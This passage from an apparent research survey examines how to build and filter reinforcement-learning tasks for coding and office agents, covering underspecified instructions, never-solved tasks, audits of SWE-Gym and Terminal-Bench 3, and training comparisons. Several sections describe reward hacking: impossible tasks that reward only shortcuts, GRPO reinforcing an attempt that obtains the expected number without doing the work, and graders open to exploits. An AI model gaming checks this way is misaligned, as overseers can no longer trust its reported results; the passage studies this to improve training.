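Judges with access to code and failed attempts do better, but they still flag sound tasks and miss faulty ones. In the revision of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. Confirmed flags accounted for only 25 of the 119 tasks whose main repair was to add an unstated requirement, and a final review of the whole collection found the other 94. Bercovich describes a false alarm in which a model judge called an instruction insufficient because a test assumed that a person was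 under three metres tall.

These errors are a good reason to have people check the results. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flags, or about two hours per flagged task, which comes to about $32,000 at $80 an hour. Running four agents on all 731 tasks would add about $22,000 at Erdil and colleagues' $7.50 per attempt. The total is roughly $74 for each task in the benchmark, which is modest next to the $200 to $2,000 that a task often costs to buy. The true cost was higher, since this estimate leaves out the judging models and the project team's time.

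The same rate would come to about $2.4 million for the 32,079 tasks in *SWE-rebench V2*, which helps explain why that project relied on models. Difficult tasks can take far longer. Bercovich reports that some Terminal-Bench tasks took their author and reviewer well over forty hours combined, which would cost more than $3,200 at the same hourly rate.

### Clear instructions and realistic ones

Repairing an underspecified task usually means adding a requirement to the instruction. Each addition can be reasonable, but together the additions can turn a request into a checklist that no manager would write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* illustrates the difference between a request and such a checklist with two instructions for merging two branches of a codebase, which means combining two sets of changes.

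The short version, at about 45 words, tells the agent to merge the login and logging branches into the main one, keep both sets of changes, use a particular merge option, and leave everything committed with the tests passing. The long version describes much the same result in about 150 words. It also forbids rewriting history, installing packages or deleting files without good reason, and it requires a named test file to cover the new behaviour from both branches.

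The short instruction sounds more like a real request, and an experienced programmer could infer most of the rules it leaves out. The requirement about the test file is harder to infer, because someone could merge both branches correctly, see every test pass and never think to check what that file covers. A grader that enforces this requirement would be fair with the long instruction but could reject good work done from the short one.

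Reflection varied how specific its instructions were in order to train the policy on both detailed and short ones. This only works if the grader for a short instruction accepts every reasonable reading of it.

Detailed instructions can also change what a task trains. Bercovich objects to tasks that agents fail for putting a dollar sign in a number field, because such tasks measure how well agents follow a format more than their skill at the work. In *FACET*, success generally fell as instructions grew longer, and 54% of failed attempts missed only one or two checks. This pattern fits Bercovich's complaint, but longer instructions also came with broader tests, so length alone may not be the cause.

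Bercovich advises being "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary". A builder can test whether a short instruction is fair by temporarily adding the method and some hints. If an agent still fails with this help, the builder should examine the grader more closely. If it passes, the builder has to decide whether the hints supplied a skill the agent should have had or a fact it could not have known.

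Facts of the second kind don't have to go into the instruction. Beam's ambiguity judge treated the codebase and its documentation as information available to the solver, so a task could fairly depend on a rule written there. The March builder's note on the $45 bank fee works the same way. The request stays as short as one a manager would send, and the agent has to find the rule as a new employee would. But the real wholesaler never had such a note, so the repaired task doesn't train the policy to notice that a rule is missing and ask somebody about it.

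## What it shows when no model solves a task

Builders who drop never-solved tasks tend to assume that most are broken, while those who keep them assume that many are just hard. Either assumption can be right, depending on the task pool and the solver, as a short calculation shows.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, 100 are so broken that no honest attempt can pass. A model attempts each task eight times and fails every attempt on 45 (5%) of the 900 sound tasks. Of the 145 tasks it never solves, 100 (69%) are broken, even though 90% of the pool is sound.

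If b is the share of the pool that is broken and u is the share of sound tasks that go unsolved, the broken share of the never-solved tasks is b / (b + (1 − b)u). Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Broken, never solved | Sound, never solved | Broken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| Stronger solver, misses 1% of sound tasks | 100 | 9 | 92% |
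| Weaker solver, misses 50% of sound tasks | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 64 attempts instead of eight | 100 | 15 | 87% |
| Cleaner pool, 1% broken | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| Worse pool, 30% broken | 300 | 35 | 90% |

The row for 64 attempts assumes that the model has a 2% chance of solving each of the 45 remaining sound tasks. If the chance is 0.1%, the model solves only two or three of them in the extra attempts, and the broken share rises only slightly, to 70%. A stronger solver raises the broken share of never-solved tasks, while a cleaner pool lowers it. After an audit that leaves 1% of tasks broken, about five in six never-solved tasks are sound, so the builder has much better reason to keep them. The 30% in the last row is roughly what OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro.

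When many tasks in a collection go unsolved, broken tasks can't account for most of them unless much of the collection is broken. All eight models tested in *ClawBench* (2026) failed the same 68 of its 153 everyday online tasks. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of knowledge work, the top eight models all failed the same 110 of 223 tasks. If 10% of the tasks in each collection were broken, broken tasks would make up at most 23% of the never-solved tasks in ClawBench and 20% in KWBench. The share was much higher in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, where 74% of never-solved tasks had faulty tests.

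The calculation also assumes that broken tasks never pass, which isn't quite true. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If models solved half of the 100 broken tasks in a similar way, the broken share of the never-solved tasks would fall to 53%, and the 50 solved ones would look sound.

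### The Terminal-Bench 3 study

The most detailed evidence on real tasks that were never solved comes from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the record of how the benchmark was built. Bercovich, a co-author, helped review the benchmark's tasks. The record covers 1,081 submissions, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, with $105,933 spent on agents. Most of the 639 scored tasks were candidates rather than finished benchmark tasks, since Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched with only 74.

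The study includes 21,219 ordinary attempts by agents, 1,605 runs of reference solutions, 1,309 empty runs, and 4,668 runs in which an agent was prompted to pass by any available route. It counts a pass as honest only if it came from an ordinary attempt, and 125 of the 639 tasks had no honest pass.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues put each of the 125 through a series of tests and gave it the first label that fitted:

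1. If the reference solution failed, the task had a broken reference. This applied to 14 tasks.
2. If infrastructure failures made up at least half of the failed ordinary attempts, the task was infrastructure-limited. There were 8 of these.
3. If there was firm evidence, independent of the score, that an agent could pass by getting round the grader, the task was passable only by an exploit. There were 4.
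4. If there was at least one recorded reference run and every such run passed, the task was a "certified-unsolved candidate". There were 78.
5. The remaining 21 tasks had uncertified solvability.

Of the 125 tasks, 26 (21%) had a demonstrated fault, 62% passed every test, and the record doesn't show whether the other 17% were sound. The proportion of broken tasks is well below the 69% in the opening example. This is plausible because the project's contributors set out to write tasks that the best models would fail, so many sound tasks would go unsolved too.

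The 78 are probably not all sound, however. Only 25 had at least two reference runs. For the other 53, the certificate rests on the only reference run in the record, and a single run would easily miss an inconsistent grader.

A larger problem is that some graders may reject other correct solutions, as many did in SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the 78 tasks were broken, the share OpenAI estimated for that benchmark, another 23 would be faulty. The true number could be lower because experts reviewed Terminal-Bench submissions for this kind of fault, or higher because overly strict graders should be most common among tasks that no model solves. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that the label doesn't prove a task is intrinsically hard or that its grader accepts every valid solution.

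The task labels are fairly stable. Moving the infrastructure threshold changed only one to three of them. Judging individual runs was harder. Repeated judgments by a panel of models were unanimous on 48 of 53 contested runs, but the panel's majority agreed with human labels on only 41.

### Two tasks with the same score

Two of the 125 tasks show how little can be concluded from a score of zero. On the first, `iron-codex`, agents failed all 33 trials. The reference solution passed and infrastructure problems didn't dominate. The median failed trial produced 275,373 tokens of output, so the agents could clearly start the task and work on it at length. The task is one of the 78 certified candidates, although 33 failures are still compatible with an average pass rate of up to about 9%.

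All 18 ordinary attempts at `pipeline-tied-weights` ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work. The zero solve rate is therefore not evidence about the task's difficulty, and another hundred attempts on the same system might not provide any.

Token counts help identify the second kind of failure, but they are less useful for distinguishing hard tasks from impossible ones. An agent can spend a long time on a task it cannot complete, and long failures are also normal on solvable tasks. When Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one.

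For tasks that agents do solve, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose tokens as a second measure of difficulty. For each of 346 tasks with at least one honest pass, they recorded the output tokens in the honest pass that used the fewest. The median was 24,829 tokens for the 217 tasks with low pass rates and 12,388 for the 129 with high ones. In a random pair with one task from each group, the task with the low pass rate would have the higher minimum 75% of the time.

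Some of that difference may come from the method. Tasks with high pass rates have more successful attempts to choose from, and the shortest of twenty successes will usually be shorter than the shortest of two. The measure also depends on how much a given model tends to write, as well as on the task's difficulty. Still, it could help a builder rank tasks that have been solved only once or twice, for which the pass rate is too imprecise to be much use.

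### Why rejected submissions look like hard ones

The record also includes 555 submissions that the project closed without accepting. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues had a model read the review discussions and assign each submission one main reason for rejection. The average honest pass rates were:

| Main reason for rejection | Mean pass rate |
|---|---|
| Not difficult enough | 64% |
| Poor quality or metadata | 45% |
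| Grader open to shortcuts | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent setup | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 17% |
| Grader fitted too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Pass rate identifies the easy tasks, but a low pass rate is nearly useless for diagnosing why a task is rarely solved, because broken, ambiguous and too-hard tasks all average between 10% and 18%. Eight attempts can't reliably distinguish 10% from 18%, and even an exact pass rate wouldn't show which tasks were ambiguous.

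Graders open to shortcuts are more worrying for anyone who filters by difficulty, because tasks rejected for this reason averaged 41%, in the middle of the range that the strictest filters keep. These averages come from one model's reading of the discussions, and many submissions had more than one fault, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Agents often failed the tasks that reviewers rejected. Of the 349 rejected submissions that agents attempted, about 42% had a pass rate of 20% or less, and only about 31% had a pass rate above one half. A builder who accepted tasks just because agents failed them would have accepted many that reviewers rejected.

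### What happens to hard tasks after repair

Repairing the pool and testing it again can also show whether unsolved tasks are broken. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026) did this with generated office tasks in *AutoGym*. Their system first writes a plan of the valid solution and the grading criteria, then builds the files and tools around it. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task eight times. The researchers called a task hard if its average score was below 0.30 and easy if it was at least 0.80.

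| | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair (350 tasks) | 57% | 13% | 30% |
| After three rounds of repair (280 tasks kept) | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The number of hard tasks fell from about 200 to 109, and the number of easy ones rose from 105 to about 143. Dropping tasks can't create easy ones, so at least about 38 tasks must have become easy because the system changed them. Noronha and colleagues attribute the shift to removing faults in environments, reference answers and graders. The system doesn't repair a valid task just because an attempt at it fails.

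They also argue that the remaining difficulty is real because 70% of the repaired tasks were hard for a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, compared with 39% for Opus. But this comparison can't show whether the 39% are difficult or broken, because both models fail broken tasks and the gap between them comes from tasks that Opus can do. Human inspection is better evidence, since inspectors checked that the answer to every retained task was reachable and that its grading criteria matched the request.

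Repairs to SWE-Bench Pro also suggest that faults are concentrated among the tasks models fail most. Before Dan and colleagues revised the benchmark, every agent setup they tried had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions they later repaired. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of them. In the final review, engineers edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks selected as the hardest (76%), whereas only about a quarter of all the tasks had their instructions changed. Some of those edits were only clarifications.

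Terminal-Bench (2026) describes a similar result for its second version, in which the project fixed 28 of 89 tasks and no task remains unsolved. Nine tasks became faulty because something outside the benchmark, such as software that the task downloads, had changed since it was built. Eight others didn't provide enough resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

The faults also wasted tokens. Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculate in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the changed tasks went to work that proved solvable in the repaired version.

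Better models also shorten the list of never-solved tasks. The best systems scored about 34% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, while Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at 65.8% on version 4.1. The versions aren't directly comparable, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Some of the rise is surely due to stronger models and some to better tasks, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. The 19 tasks needed fixing even after domain experts, reference runs and deliberate cheating attempts had screened them, which is a good reason not to treat a certificate as permanent.

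### Why impossible tasks do more than waste money

Attempts at a sound task that is too hard waste computation until the policy improves. An impossible task can also teach the policy to take shortcuts, because only a shortcut can earn a reward. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses such tasks to measure cheating, since any pass means that the model has violated the instruction. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that in training, the reward reinforces cheating just as it would a real solution.

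GRPO makes the effect worse. Suppose the March rubric requires the balance from the accountant's revised workbook, $215,305, which nobody can derive from files that stop on 31 March. Seven attempts reconcile the account carefully and fail. One obtains the expected number without doing the reconciliation and passes. GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65 and each careful attempt −0.38, so training makes the policy more likely to take the shortcut and less likely to do the accounting. On a sound task, honest attempts can also pass and be rewarded.

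A difficulty filter gives little protection against an impossible task that can be exploited. Until the policy finds a shortcut, the task has a pass rate of zero and the filter removes it. Once the policy finds a shortcut that works one time in eight, the pass rate rises to 12.5%, and a filter that keeps tasks with pass rates between 10% and 90% lets the task back in. The four tasks in the Terminal-Bench 3 record that agents could pass only through an exploit carry this risk.

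The best argument against keeping never-solved tasks in the pool in the hope that they are just hard is that training may reward a shortcut. A team may be able to afford $60 per visit to an uncertified task. But if the task is impossible, the first accepted attempt will be a shortcut, and GRPO will give it a large advantage because it is so rare. Somebody should read the first accepted attempt at any such task before training on it.

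### Settling a single case

Suppose no model has passed the year-long reconciliation in 64 attempts and the builder wants to know why. The logs are the easiest evidence to check. If most attempts ended because a file wouldn't open or the machine ran out of memory, the zero pass rate doesn't measure accounting ability. The builder should also run the reference solution several more times on the system used for training.

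If the attempts ran normally, the next step is to read them. Bercovich recommends running trials in batches of five, looking for what the failures have in common, and checking whether they match what the author expected to be difficult. The year-long task is supposed to be hard because some errors surface only months later. Failures that come from missing those errors support the author's claim. If attempts find every error but lose the reward over the name of a worksheet, the task is hard for the wrong reason.

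Agreement among failed attempts is another warning sign. If 40 of the 64 attempts arrive at the same year-end balance, $90 away from the reference, an accountant should check the reference before anyone concludes that the models are weak. Bercovich considers such agreement usually "fishy" but sometimes harmless, because models can share a misconception. Wrong answers scattered over many balances are more consistent with a hard task.

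Sometimes the reviewer says that a fact is missing from the task, and the author says that a solver should know it because, for example, every accountant does. Bercovich advises asking the author for an authoritative source, then adding the fact to the instruction and checking the pass rate. If it jumps from zero to nearly 100%, the task was mostly testing whether the model knew that one fact. Bercovich thinks such a task is weak even if the fact is standard in the field.

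Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a more systematic version, which they haven't yet run. The builder would write a series of hints in advance and add them one at a time over repeated trials, keeping the model, time limit, environment and grader the same. Success after a small hint would suggest the task had lacked some context. If the model needed extensive guidance, the difficulty would more likely be real.

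The strongest single piece of evidence that a task is sound is a correct solution from someone who hasn't seen the reference, such as an outside expert. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the grader accepts such an expert's work on 80% of sound tasks and 5% of broken ones. If the task has a 69% chance of being broken, as in the opening example, a pass lowers that chance to 12% and a failure raises it to 91%.

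## Whether pass-rate filtering produces better models

Filtering out useless tasks saves computation, but developers mainly want to know whether it makes the trained model better at real work. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of one model on unfiltered, filtered and audited coding tasks and comparing them on tasks none of them had seen. Dropping never-solved tasks brought no detectable gain, while auditing brought a modest one.

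Their tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from Python projects. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training coding agents on the collection raised their success rates by up to 19 percentage points, so it is useful despite its faults.

### An audit that has to produce a rejected fix

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rate every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests. An assertion is a single check, such as whether a function returns a certain value. If either model flagged an assertion as one that might reject a correct fix, agents running on the two models wrote alternative fixes. These fixes followed the problem statement but handled the suspect detail differently from the reference solution.

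The researchers then ran the tests on the alternatives. They counted a task as faulty only if the tests rejected an alternative that the model that produced it judged a reasonable reading of the statement. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, the two models also reviewed each other's fixes and debated, which cleared 171 of the tasks.

Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were judged to have a test that rejected some correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the problem statement never requested. Exact strings, unspecified interfaces and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

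The faults were more common in tasks that the model failed. The training sample of original tasks contained 77 that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts and 435 that it sometimes solved. Tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the never-solved tasks and 20% of the sometimes-solved ones, not counting tasks that the audit repaired. The raters hadn't seen any pass rates, so they couldn't have blamed the tests just because the model failed.

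Further attempts made a zero pass rate a stronger sign that a task was faulty. Zhang and colleagues gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at each task in the wider pool that it had never solved. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% were faulty, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once.

The 20% figure for sometimes-solved tasks is less certain than the 74% figure for never-solved tasks. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed that the assertion required something the task left undetermined in all eight cases from never-solved tasks, but in only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. If a fault counts only when both models confirm it, the share falls from 74% to 68% for never-solved tasks and from 20% to 13% for sometimes-solved ones.

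Some cases are a matter of opinion. In one, the statement described a problem with zero-dimensional arrays, and the test also tried a plain integer. In one model's assessment, this went beyond the request. The other model's assessment noted that the statement had named the underlying cause and demonstrated it on an integer.

### Which faults reach the policy

A faulty task affects training only if some attempts pass and others fail. In one faulty version of the March task, the rubric requires the balance from the revised workbook, $215,305, which nobody can derive from the files. All eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the policy doesn't change. In another, the rubric requires the words "advance payment", and two of the eight attempts guess them. Training then makes that guess more likely. A filter that requires at least one success removes the first version, which only wastes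 computation, but keeps the second.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each situation arose when they trained on the original tasks. Their three runs produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts, of which 2,365 were mixed:

| Tasks in the original set | Number of tasks | Groups (approximate) | Mixed groups | Share of all mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, never solved before training | 57 | 430 | 21 | 0.9% |
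| Faulty, sometimes solved | 85 | 640 | 461 | 19.5% |
| All others | 370 | 2,780 | 1,883 | 79.6% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups that faulty tasks produce. The remaining faulty tasks look like good training material because they gave a mixed group about 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the tasks in the last row. A filter based on varied rewards would therefore be no more likely to reject them than the tasks in the last row.

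One of the 85 comes from pandas, a data-analysis library. The task was to add a warning that a certain way of loading data would be removed in a future version, but the problem statement didn't give the wording. The hidden test required the original programmers' sentence word for word. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, probably because the model had seen later versions of pandas before this training began. Four others failed only the test that checked the wording.

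GRPO therefore pushed the policy towards two attempts that reproduced a sentence the model had never been shown, and away from four that appeared to have completed the task. Over six groups on this task, 8 attempts passed and 15 failed only the test that checked for that sentence. When the researchers removed the wording check, 11 of the 15 passed.

Even a never-solved task can occasionally train the policy toward the wrong behavior. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the statement required splitting long results from one function into pages. The tests also required this for a second function that the statement didn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one rewarded.

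Some failed attempts on a faulty task are wrong anyway, so training on a mixed group from such a task doesn't always teach the policy something wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many attempts had failed unfairly by disabling the suspect assertions on 20 sometimes-solved tasks where they could do so cleanly, then grading the failed attempts again. About 30% now passed, and 26 of the 49 mixed groups contained at least one of these. So in roughly half of the groups that trained the policy on those tasks, at least one attempt had been penalised despite passing every other test.

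If only the faults that both models confirmed are counted, faulty tasks that were sometimes solved accounted for 12.2% of the mixed groups instead of 19.5%. The filter barely changes either share.

### The training comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on four sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set contained the 77 never-solved and 435 sometimes-solved tasks.
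- The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with other sometimes-solved ones.
- The audited set came from tasks that had survived the audit, and closely matched the original set's mix of pass rates. The two sets shared 314 tasks, and 42 audited tasks had repaired instructions.
- The fourth set had the same tasks as the audited set, plus new tests designed to catch wrong fixes.

Each run lasted 80 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step. The researchers trained on every set three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. They picked each run's best checkpoint on 100 development tasks, then tested it on 397 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

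| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Original | 60.2 ± 2.1 | 53.5 ± 2.1 | +1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3 ± 2.1 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | +0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6 ± 1.1 | 56.2 ± 1.3 | +3.9 ± 1.2 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 57.3 ± 3.7 | +4.5 ± 2.2 |

On the first benchmark, training on the audited set gave a score 2.4 points higher than training on the original set, and on the second, 2.7 points higher. Training on the filtered set gave a slightly higher score than the original on SWE-bench Verified and a lower one on SWE-Bench Pro.

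The filter did achieve its immediate purpose. Groups in which every attempt failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3% of the total, and mixed groups rose from 61.6% to 70.8%. Only 65.9% of the audited set's groups were mixed, so the filtered set should have produced a better model if the number of mixed groups were all that mattered. But faulty tasks that were sometimes solved supplied 19.9% of the filtered set's mixed groups, about the same share as before filtering.

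### How much three runs can show

The evidence that auditing helps is fairly good but not overwhelming. Averaged over both benchmarks, the three runs trained on the audited set gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points, and the three trained on the original set gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. Every audited run beat every original run, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the sets were equally good. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in average gain runs from about zero to five points.

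The result for filtering is much weaker. One filtered run finished 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-Bench Pro. Without that run, the filtered set's average gain rises to 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4. By the same rough calculation, the effect of filtering could be anywhere from six points worse to five points better than no filter.

The comparison shows only that this filter produced no gain large enough to detect in three runs, not that filtering is useless.

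The filter also had little left to remove. Never-solved tasks made up 54% of the pool, but Zhang and colleagues had already capped them at 15% of the original set and excluded always-solved tasks from all four sets. A builder who starts from an unscreened collection has far more useless groups to remove.

Training on the audited and original sets gave similar scores on the development tasks until step 40, so a shorter experiment might have found no difference. The score with the original set peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the score with the audited set ended at 53.0%.

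The audit could have helped in two ways. It removed tasks whose tests rejected correct work, and it replaced faulty never-solved tasks with never-solved tasks that the policy could eventually pass. During training, attempts succeeded 7.6% of the time on the audited never-solved tasks and 0.8% of the time on the faulty ones. The audited never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups in their set, compared with 2.6% for the original ones. The experiment can't separate the two effects. If the second effect matters, that is a reason to keep valid tasks that no attempt has solved yet.

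Zhang and colleagues list several other limitations. They used one model, one agent program, one training method and one source of tasks. The audited set combines removals, repairs and replacements, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them. The verdicts depend on models' judgments of what counts as a reasonable fix, and the benchmarks used for the final scores may also contain faults.

### Wrong work that passes

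The study also measured false positives among the 1,854 distinct passing fixes that the untrained model had written for the audited tasks. Zhang and colleagues counted a fix as wrong only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that worked in both the original code and the reference solution. By that rule, 26% were wrong, and another 37% remained undetermined. The two human checkers agreed with 10 and 12 of the 15 "wrong" verdicts they examined, so the 26% may include some correct fixes, but the rule also misses incomplete fixes.

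False positives made up between 19% and 36% of passing fixes at every level of difficulty, so a pass-rate filter cannot avoid them by keeping only tasks of a certain difficulty.

The researchers turned the scripts into 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. These caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample from training. Rewards on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points. The new tests caused the drop, since applying them to fixes from the earlier runs lowered those rewards by about as much. In the two seeds compared, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the earlier policy would have.

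Scores on the two benchmarks didn't change detectably either. Those benchmarks may accept the same sort of wrong fix, so they couldn't show whether the policy had become more careful.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in Arctic-SWE, their project to strengthen weak tests, though from single runs. A model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. The model trained on the same 4,889 tasks with the old tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. The audit had judged the old tests too weak for all of these tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to only 28% of theirs.

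Both studies give reasons not to choose tasks by training reward. In Arctic-SWE, the policy trained with weak tests had solved 40.9% of its tasks in all eight attempts in a group by step 250, compared with 29.0% for the policy trained with strong tests, but the weak-test policy did worse on new problems. In the SWE-Gym study, training reward was higher on the filtered set than on the original or audited set.

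### Good tasks against rejected ones

Other comparisons also favour checking the tasks, but their designs make the benefit hard to measure. Liu and colleagues trained one model on 7,500 tasks that passed their audit and another on 7,500 that had passed only the usual before-and-after test runs. The model trained on the audited tasks did better at all five points where they compared the two. However, the audit had rejected about 91% of the tasks in the second set, compared with about 58% of the whole pool, so auditing an ordinary collection should produce a smaller improvement.

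*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, compares audited tasks with an ordinary collection. For the audit, an agent explored each task's environment and judged whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. Tasks that were never solved were more often of poor quality, as in SWE-Gym. Removing poor tasks improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, while results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

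The paper plots these gains as curves but does not state their size. The quality filter probably also made the collection easier, since many of the never-solved tasks were poor. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from having more mixed groups, which a pass-rate filter also provides.

Snorkel AI has reported the largest contrast. In the talk *Task Fidelity Scaling Laws*, Crawford (2026) described training the same model once on tasks that had passed Snorkel's checks and once on rejected tasks, with equal computation and equal numbers of tasks. The model improved by about 6% with the accepted tasks and about 1% with the rejected ones. Crawford didn't name the model, the test or the metric, or say whether the figures were percentage points. Snorkel sells training data, so it benefits if customers believe that carefully checked tasks are worth paying for.

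Snorkel's checks require tasks to be non-trivial as well as correct. The accepted tasks had lower pass rates than the rejected ones and needed twice as many tool calls. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of quality. When a listener asked about training on accepted and rejected tasks together, Crawford had no result to report.

### Where filtering by pass rate does help

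The best evidence for filtering on coding tasks comes from Du and colleagues, who trained on four pools of 951 tasks, keeping other settings the same. Three pools came from the tasks that passed their difficulty screening. The fourth was a random sample of the unscreened collection, most of which the screening model never solved.

Training on the full screened range gave an average success rate of 67.1% on SWE-bench Verified after the first steps. Training on one half of that range gave 67.0%, and training on the other half gave 64.0%. The model trained on the unscreened pool finished with the same score it started with. The gap between the two halves deserves little weight, because these are single runs and the researchers had to correct the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points for lost attempts. The lack of improvement from the unscreened pool is easier to believe, because only about 130 of its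 951 tasks were likely to give mixed groups.

This doesn't contradict the SWE-Gym result. Filtering raised the share of tasks the model sometimes solved from about 14% to 100% in Du and colleagues' experiment, and from 85% to 100% in Zhang and colleagues'. Du and colleagues saw a large gain and Zhang and colleagues saw no gain, as one would expect if filters work mainly by avoiding wasted attempts.

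A test in Arctic-SWE supports that explanation. Its training system retires a task after the policy fails all eight attempts on three successive visits. The model averaged 53.2% on SWE-bench Verified with this rule and 53.9% without it, a difference well within the noise. The system keeps sampling until it has 16 mixed groups for each update, so the policy gets the same number with or without the rule. The rule reduces the number of attempts needed to find them.

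A filter can thus produce a better model from a fixed number of attempts without improving what the model learns from each useful task. How much it helps depends on how many useless tasks the collection contains.

### Why gains in mathematics need not carry over

Bae and colleagues found that filtering improved scores in mathematics. But their competition problems, unlike most work tasks, usually have one answer and include everything needed to find it. If a model gets the answer right three times in eight, it probably finds the problem moderately hard. A model that passes a work task at the same rate may have the necessary skill in every attempt but correctly guess an unwritten convention in only three.

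The same reasoning applies to games with exact rules, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The game determines whether the boxes are in place, so varied rewards reflect real differences in play. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports that keeping groups of attempts with varied rewards improved a small model at Sokoban, although stricter filtering wasn't always better.

Filtering also did not help in mathematics when the reference answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with wrong reference answers for half of the problems. DAPO, which discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, did about as well as plain GRPO on the same data. On a standard mathematics test, both scored more than three points below GRPO trained with correct answers.

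Their other experiment, which is closer to office work, trained models to turn questions in ordinary language into database queries. The researchers checked 600 training examples that people had labelled and found errors in 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5–12% lower than training on the corrected ones. Real mistakes by human annotators can evidently lower accuracy by more than filtering is usually claimed to raise it.

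The kind of grading error matters as well as the number. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse. A test that requires a memorised sentence creates the second kind of error, because the policy can learn to supply that sentence.

The filters also differed. The mathematics gains came from measuring pass rates throughout training and removing the tasks with the highest and lowest rates, while Zhang and colleagues measured pass rates once and removed only the tasks that were never solved. Bae and colleagues also found no gain from filtering once, so the null result on SWE-Gym provides little evidence about filters that remeasure pass rates as the policy changes.

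### An experiment that would decide

The SWE-Gym study has no set that is both audited and filtered by pass rate. A decisive experiment would draw four sets from the same collection: untouched, filtered, audited, and both audited and filtered. The untouched set should keep the collection's natural share of never-solved tasks, which was 54% in Zhang and colleagues' pool, so that the filter has enough to remove.

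The combined set would also help explain why auditing works. If filtering an audited set left the gain from auditing intact, that gain would come mainly from removing tests that reject correct work. A smaller gain would mean that valid tasks that were never solved had contributed to it.

Each set should get the same total number of attempts, including those used to measure pass rates. Comparing the sets at equal numbers of updates, as the Arctic-SWE test did, would hide the filter's main advantage. The experiment should also include a filter that re-measures pass rates during training. The final scores should come from tasks whose graders have passed an audit.

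Three runs are too few to detect a small difference reliably. Given the spread between runs in the SWE-Gym study, detecting a difference of 2.5 points four times out of five would take about nine or ten runs per set, and detecting one point would take about fifty. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), choosing tasks with predicted success rates near 50% improved small models by 0.8 points, and even after 36 seeds the 95% interval ran from 0.4 to 1.3.

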